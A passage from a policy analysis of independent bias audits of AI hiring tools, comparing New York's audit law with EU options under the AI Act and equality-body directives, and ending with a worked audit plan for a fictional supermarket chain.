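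The claim that payment changes the results of bias audits is so far an inference. No study of New York's law compares auditors paid by the employer with auditors paid by someone else, and Wright and colleagues could not determine whether auditors had reported false measurements. The best evidence is an experiment they cite on pollution audits in India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution as lower than it was. Auditors reported it more accurately when the researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked their work. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment, but it shows that auditors respond to incentives.

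The interviews by Groves and colleagues provide weaker but more direct evidence. Many auditors had worked with their clients before, and several also sold them advice on reducing bias. Two interviewees pointed out that American law prohibits financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some early bias audits were done by another department of the same company, which employers had argued was independent. The city's guidance rules this out.

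Some auditors defended working closely with clients. One said this was necessary because clients needed better data before an audit could be any good. Others thought that an auditor should only assess a system, and two refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Advice on how to collect records can improve an audit, but an auditor that later has to judge a correction it recommended has a conflict of interest.

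Verma and colleagues argue that external auditors reduce the influence of developers' own judgements, and that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders. Evidence from New York supports the second point, since some employers there published figures that the EU's AI Act would let a provider keep in its technical documentation. This is a good reason to prefer a paid outside auditor to none, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose the auditor.

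### A pass as an advertisement

Some companies presented their New York audits as proof that their software was fair. Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that claimed its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and displayed every result in green, marked "clear".

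One auditor gave formal verdicts on whether software had "passed", even where the sex or ethnicity of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a product. Its clients may all have had good software, or employers may have kept failed audits private, as other auditors said some of their clients had. These examples show that companies use audits as advertising, but not how common this is or whether it misleads customers.

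Audit reports should arguably give a clear verdict, because few job applicants can interpret a table of 23 impact ratios. Wright and colleagues found that none of the reports they collected explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to reach a conclusion, but to follow published guidelines when they do. New York's law sets no pass mark, so an auditor who awards a pass there is applying a standard that the auditor or the client chose.

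## Setting up an independent bias audit in the EU

No EU law requires an independent party to check whether hiring software treats groups equally. The AI Act gives public authorities some of the powers such an audit would need, and two directives on equality bodies add others, but nobody has a duty to use them together. An audit's designer must decide which systems to cover, who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, which results require action and who is told the results.

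### Which systems to audit, and when

Providers can test for bias before launch, and outsiders can examine how the system has affected people after about a year of use. Verma and colleagues warn that correcting a problem at that stage can take a long time, during which the harm continues. But some bias appears only in real use, as it did in Amsterdam's pilot.

Some employers have too few applicants to be audited individually. If 200 small firms each receive 50 applications a year through the same tool, an auditor can test the tool on 10,000 applications but will learn little about any one firm. Regular audits suit systems that assess thousands of people for one organisation. An authority could audit some of the other systems at random and others because of complaints. Random selection gives every provider a reason to prepare. In the theoretical model by Burnat and Davidson, strong enough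 audit rights lead a provider to reduce harm even if its customers depend on it too much to complain.

The European Commission can already extend outside assessment from biometrics to the other uses in Annex III. Article 43(6) lets it do so by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission must consider how well providers' internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The power runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. The Commission would also need a second delegated act to add hiring and credit systems to the EU's list of codes, because member states cannot designate a notified body for those systems until the list includes them.

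Even then, the assessment would happen before launch and focus on procedures and documents. It would be a second check on the provider's self-evaluation but would not measure outcomes at a customer's company. Making outcome audits compulsory would require new legislation. A member state could perhaps introduce such a requirement for employers on its own, because Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows national rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. However, it is unclear whether job applicants count as workers.

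### Who appoints and pays the auditor

The simplest arrangement is for the company to hire an auditor, as in New York and under the Digital Services Act. It costs the public nothing, and the contract can settle access in advance, but the auditor has to please the company to be hired again. Alternatively, an authority could assign auditors at random from a list and pay them from a fund that all providers pay into. The experiment with pollution audits in India gives this option some support.

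The table uses Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence, from 0 to 3, to compare arrangements that EU law already allows.

| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control under Annex VI | Provider | Provider | 1, or 0 if the developers check their own work |
| Private auditor hired voluntarily | Provider | Provider | 2 |
| Notified body | Usually the provider | Provider | 3 according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, but closer to 2 by their own definition |
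| Auditor appointed by the AI Office | AI Office | AI Office, which can recover its costs from a company that broke the rules | 3 |
| Inquiry by an equality body | Equality body | Public budget | 3 if national law gives it enforceable access |

Ghanem and Al-Bander's score of 3 for notified bodies is generous, since providers normally choose the body and pay its fees. Under the amended Act, the Commission entrusts the assessment of biometric systems that the AI Office supervises to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, but the provider still pays.

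The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models and some systems built on them. Under the new Article 75a(7), it may appoint independent external auditors to help it monitor compliance with the Act. It can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. If the company refuses to submit to an investigation, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

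These powers would suit a bias audit well, but they cover few of the systems in Annex III. They apply if one company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, or if the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. A small firm's hiring tool built on another company's language model remains under national supervision. The AI Office also has no duty to appoint anyone. It may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a rejected applicant may be unable to use the auditor's figures in a discrimination case.

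National legislators could give their own authorities similar powers. A flat contribution from providers would be a better way to fund audits than recovering costs from those that break the rules, because an authority that recovers its costs only when it finds a violation has an incentive to find violations.

### Independent technology and evidence

An auditor can be financially independent and still repeat the system's mistakes. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 suitable women. The auditor uses a language model to assess the same 1,000 women, and it wrongly classes 100 of them as unsuitable. If its errors are independent of the tool's, it will class 90 of the 100 rejected women as suitable. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both systems come from the same family of models, it will class only 45 as suitable.

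Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore also grade shared technology and the quality of the evidence, again from 0 to 3, and give the whole audit the lowest of the three grades. A company's own account of what its system did gets a 0 for evidence, and logs that the provider could alter get a 1. A 2 requires signed records and an outside witness who holds a digital fingerprint of them that would reveal any later change. A 3 also requires technology that prevents the provider from inventing records. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but does not require protection against tampering.

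Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what their grades might mean in practice, using values they chose themselves rather than measurements. In one example, an external firm that used the audited company's own family of models found and reported 8.9% of the hardest faults. An internal team with different technology and better-protected records found and reported 51.6%. The calculations also included audits that failed the proposed minimum for high-risk systems but worked better than one that met it. An audit report should therefore give all three grades instead of only the lowest.

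The scheme is meant for AI agents, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a conventional audit is enough for a program that only scores applications for a human. For most hiring tools, payment and evidence will matter more than shared technology. Protected records can also be incomplete. A log with a valid fingerprint is still misleading if it leaves out everyone an earlier filter rejected, so each record should specify which applicants it covers and which it leaves out.

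### Qualifications and accreditation

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, the procedures by which a company governs its use of AI. Accreditation under it is useful evidence that a certifier is impartial and can assess these procedures. But a management certificate can confirm only that a provider tests its software on schedule, not that the software selects women as often as men. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard also does not cover shared technology or the quality of evidence.

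A bias auditor needs to know statistics, discrimination law, data protection and the field in which the system is used. One person rarely has all these skills, so accrediting teams makes more sense. An accreditation body could test every team on the same artificial dataset containing several hidden disparities, including one that disappears when the figures for all jobs are pooled and one that affects only older women. Teams that missed them, or reported gaps that were due to chance, would not qualify. No EU rule currently requires such a test.

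### Access to the system and its results

National market surveillance authorities already have more access than most private auditors could negotiate. Under the current text of the law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, a provider must give them full access to its documentation and the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

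Which authority has these powers depends on the system. Financial supervisors normally oversee banks' credit models, while data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, oversee systems for policing, migration and the courts. A financial supervisor understands loan losses but may have little experience with discrimination, so it may need help from the equality body.

The most important records for an outcome audit show whom an employer invited or rejected. The rules on documents, development data and source code do not mention these records, but Article 74 also extends the general investigative powers in EU product law to deployers, so an authority can probably request them from the employer. A private auditor has no such right and needs a contract to get access.

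An audit also needs records, but deployers only have to keep logs for six months, which may not be enough if the audit covers a year. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to keep data for longer. But if an authority tells an employer in January that it will audit the year's decisions, recruiters may take more care than usual to avoid discrimination until December. It would be better to require every large deployer to keep the necessary records for a fixed period, and to choose which employers to audit afterwards.

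### What equality bodies can request

Under Article 77 of the AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, could originally ask a provider or deployer directly for documents that the Act requires. Since the 2026 amendment, they have had to send requests to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access "without undue delay" and obtain the documents from the company if necessary. The change gives companies a single point of contact and extends the right of access from documentation to other information. But an equality body now depends on an authority that may have different priorities, and the law sets no deadline in days.

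Equality bodies keep any power they already have under other laws to request information directly from companies. If the documents do not show whether a breach of fundamental rights has occurred, equality bodies can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. Under *Article 77, EU AI Act*, the authority must organise the tests within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that requested them. This is the closest current provision to a right to an independent bias audit. An equality body could use it to request a paired test of a hiring tool even if no applicant has complained.

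*Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024) strengthens the powers of equality bodies. It covers discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin; on sex, in social security and access to goods and services; and on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, at work. A companion law, Directive 2024/1500, sets the same standards for bodies that deal with equality between women and men at work. The standards draw partly on a recommendation by the Council of Europe's commission against racism and intolerance.

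Member states must let equality bodies investigate possible discrimination and give them effective rights to the information they need to establish whether it occurred. The bodies must be able to issue a reasoned opinion or a binding decision. They must also have the right to submit observations to courts, and the right either to bring cases on behalf of victims, support victims' cases or sue in their own name. The directive's preamble cites a Court of Justice judgment confirming that discrimination can exist without an identified victim.

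The directives do not extend the areas in which EU law prohibits discrimination. Outside those areas, an equality body has these powers only if national law grants them.

### Delays and a shortage of staff

Member states had until 19 June 2026 to write the two directives into national law. In July, according to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, 22 of the 27 had not reported that they had fully done so. The other five were Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden. The 22 governments had two months to reply. According to ENIL's *The EU takes legal action against Member States*, the Commission can next issue a formal opinion and then take a country to the Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties.

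A country on the list may still have a capable equality body. The Dutch equality body, for example, measured the disparity in the childcare benefits scandal years before the deadline, though the Netherlands is on the list. But in a country with weaker laws, the equality body may have to rely on Article 77 and the market surveillance authority's help.

Many equality bodies probably lack the staff to use their new powers on AI. When the European Union adopted the directive in 2024, it acknowledged that many had problems with resources, independence and powers. The directive requires governments to provide the staff, technology and money they need, but sets no minimum budget or staffing level. Only its non-binding preamble mentions having enough resources to assess automated systems. *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination* considers these bodies the best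 placed to protect people, but only if they are independent and have enough staff, technology and money.

In 2026 the European Union set indicators for monitoring how equality bodies work, including feedback from the bodies themselves. These should provide better evidence. Until the results are available, it is safest to assume that most equality bodies can recognise a suspicious case but need outside statisticians to test it.

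Equinet's *Understanding the New EU Directives on Standards for Equality Bodies* (2024), a legal guide from the network of European equality bodies, argues that governments can and should go beyond the directives' minimum standards. ENIL, which campaigns for disabled people's right to live independently, wants governments to ensure that equality bodies do not exist "only in name". For AI, the most useful addition would be a small technical team that several authorities share, because few will have enough cases to justify a full team of their own.

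### Access to sensitive data

Article 4a of the AI Act may prevent a provider or deployer from giving an outside auditor data on applicants' ethnic origin or religion. Legislators could solve this by allowing an auditor appointed by a public authority to use the data under the article's safeguards. The auditor could work on a secure computer at the authority and take away only totals.

Equality bodies may not need to wait for this change. The preamble of Directive 2024/1499 says that they may have to use special categories of data and that member states should provide safeguards in national law, such as encryption and limits on storage. A national law could therefore allow an equality body to match an employer's decisions with data on origin from the statistics office. It could also allow the office to keep a sealed copy until a repeat audit, avoiding the problem created by the deletion rule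 in Article 4a.

### Criteria, publication and consequences

A bias audit should have a threshold at which the company must explain its results, rather than a fixed pass mark or no threshold at all. A pass mark would be easy to enforce, but providers would aim for it, and courts could still find discrimination in systems that passed. With no threshold, a company could publish a bad result and do nothing. The threshold could be, for example, a selection rate for one group that is less than 90% of another's, where the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The company would then have to identify the reason and show that it has looked for a less harmful alternative. A smaller gap could trigger the same duty if it recurs for three years. The 90% figure would be a policy choice, and a result below it would not prove discrimination.

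The auditor should also examine whether the company can justify each important criterion. Amnesty International found that the official investigations of the Dutch student-grant checks lacked this step. Commission guidelines could list the figures that every report should contain, but they would not be binding.

The public should be able to see an audit's main figures, its methods and the company's response. Current law provides only part of this. Equality bodies must publish at least summaries of the opinions and decisions they consider particularly relevant. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations, but not its auditors' reports. Confidentiality rules also cover documents an equality body obtains through Article 77. A new law could require a public register that lists every audit when it begins, so that companies could not hide bad results as some employers did in New York.

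An audit that finds a serious problem can already have consequences. Depending on national law, an equality body can recommend or order changes. It can also take the findings to court, where a statistical gap may shift the burden of proof to the employer. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority can require a company to remove a risk to fundamental rights even if the system complies with the Act, so a provider cannot rely on perfect documents alone. However, there is no automatic duty to respond to an audit by a deadline.

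### Cost and capacity

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements. Verifying compliance would cost a further €3,000 to €7,500. A thorough outcome audit would cost much more. If it takes 85 working days at €800 a day, it would cost €68,000, or 0.85% of the €8 million annual turnover of Merel, the fictional software company.

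Audits are more affordable if providers share the cost. Suppose 200 providers pay into a fund and an authority audits 20 randomly chosen providers each year. The audits cost €1.36 million a year, or €6,800 per provider, which is within the Commission's range for verification. A one in ten chance of an audit also changes Merel's incentives. If the audit would reveal any violation and lead to the maximum fine of €240,000, the expected fine for breaking the rules is €24,000 a year.

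Twenty such audits would take 1,700 working days, roughly the annual work of eight people. That is a lot for a single equality body but feasible for a team that a country's authorities share. The shortage of notified bodies is a good reason not to extend compulsory pre-launch assessment to every use in Annex III at once. It is a weaker objection to outcome audits, because statisticians and equality experts can do them without being notified bodies.

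### Standards, trade secrets and false reassurance

Verma and colleagues point out that AI auditors lack the established tools and measures that financial auditors have. Without common methods, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same system. But auditors first need to know how many people in each group applied, passed the software's filter and got an interview. These counts will be useful whatever the European bias standard eventually contains. Algorithm Audit had no such standard when it used similar counts to trace the disparity in the student-grant checks.

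Audits can protect the trade secrets that companies may object to revealing. An outcome audit does not need the source code, and an authority that obtains the code must keep it confidential. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that trade secrets do not automatically override a person's right to an explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The case concerned individuals rather than auditors, but it shows that a neutral authority can examine secret information without making it public.

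The danger of false reassurance is harder to remove. New York vendors have used narrow audits to advertise their software as free of bias, and an official European audit would be more persuasive. The audit report should therefore name the version, employer, jobs and period that the auditor examined, without awarding a seal or a general pass. It should expire when the provider changes the software significantly. The authority should also be able to penalise companies that misrepresent the findings.

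### An audit plan for one hiring tool

Suppose a supermarket chain uses Merel's software throughout 2028 to rank 12,000 applicants for jobs in its shops and interviews about one in five. In January 2029 the market surveillance authority selects the chain for an audit and appoints an accredited team that has never worked for either company.

| Weeks | Step | Access needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
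| 1–2 | Register the groups, measures and thresholds | None | 5 |
| 3–5 | Collect the records and check that they are complete | The chain's applications, scores, cut-offs and interview decisions | 10 |
| 4–9 | Compare outcomes between groups | Totals by origin from the statistics office | 15 |
| 6–9 | Run paired tests | A test interface with the chain's settings | 10 |
| 6–10 | Have outside recruiters assess a sample | 1,000 applications without names or scores | 25 |
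| 8–12 | Examine the design and possible alternatives | Merel's documents, developers and test versions, and the chain's recruiters | 10 |
| 13–16 | Get comments on the facts and publish the report | None | 10 |

The auditors check that the records are complete by comparing the number of applications in the log with the number of confirmation e-mails the chain sent. They also look for applicants whom a filter removed before the software ranked them.

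The plan names three main comparisons, so the auditors divide the 5% significance level by three to limit false alarms. If the chain invites 20% of the better-treated group, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting gaps of the following sizes.

| Comparison | Applicants | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,000 and 6,000 | 2.3 percentage points |
| Applicants with and without a non-European background | 1,800 and 10,200 | 3.1 percentage points |
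| Applicants aged 55 or over and younger applicants | 1,200 and 10,800 | 3.7 percentage points |

To compare its decisions by origin, the chain sends them to the statistics office, which adds the applicants' backgrounds and returns only totals. The office may need a new legal basis to do this for a private employer. If the office lacks one, the chain could ask applicants about their origin in a voluntary survey, under the conditions of Article 4a. The chain would run the auditors' calculation on the answers and give them only totals, as Amsterdam did for the journalists.

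For each of the three characteristics, the auditors submit about 1,570 pairs of invented applications through the test interface. This is enough to detect a gap of 2 percentage points if 6% of the pairs get different decisions. Recruiters never see these applications, so the test does not waste their time or displace real applicants.

Two outside recruiters also assess 500 applications from women and 500 from men, spending six minutes on each. If they consider 300 of each sex suitable, the auditors can compare how often the software rejected suitable women and suitable men. This comparison has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so it can reveal only a large difference.

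Suppose the chain invited 1,200 men (20%) and 1,020 women (17%) to interviews. The impact ratio is 0.85, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points. The paired tests show no difference between male and female names, and the recruiters invited recommended women and men at the same rate. The auditors then find that the software deducts points for career breaks. When they rerun the ranking without this deduction and keep the number of interviews the same, 1,155 men and 1,065 women would be invited. This halves the gap, and the new ranking matches the outside recruiters' judgments as often as the old one did.

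The published report includes these figures, the results for the other groups and the three grades for the audit's independence. It concludes that the career-break rule accounts for about half the gap between women and men, and that the cause of the other half is unknown. It also concludes that the chain would struggle to defend the rule as necessary, but does not decide whether the chain broke the law. Merel and the chain have one month to correct the software or explain why they will not. The auditors repeat the comparison on next year's applicants.
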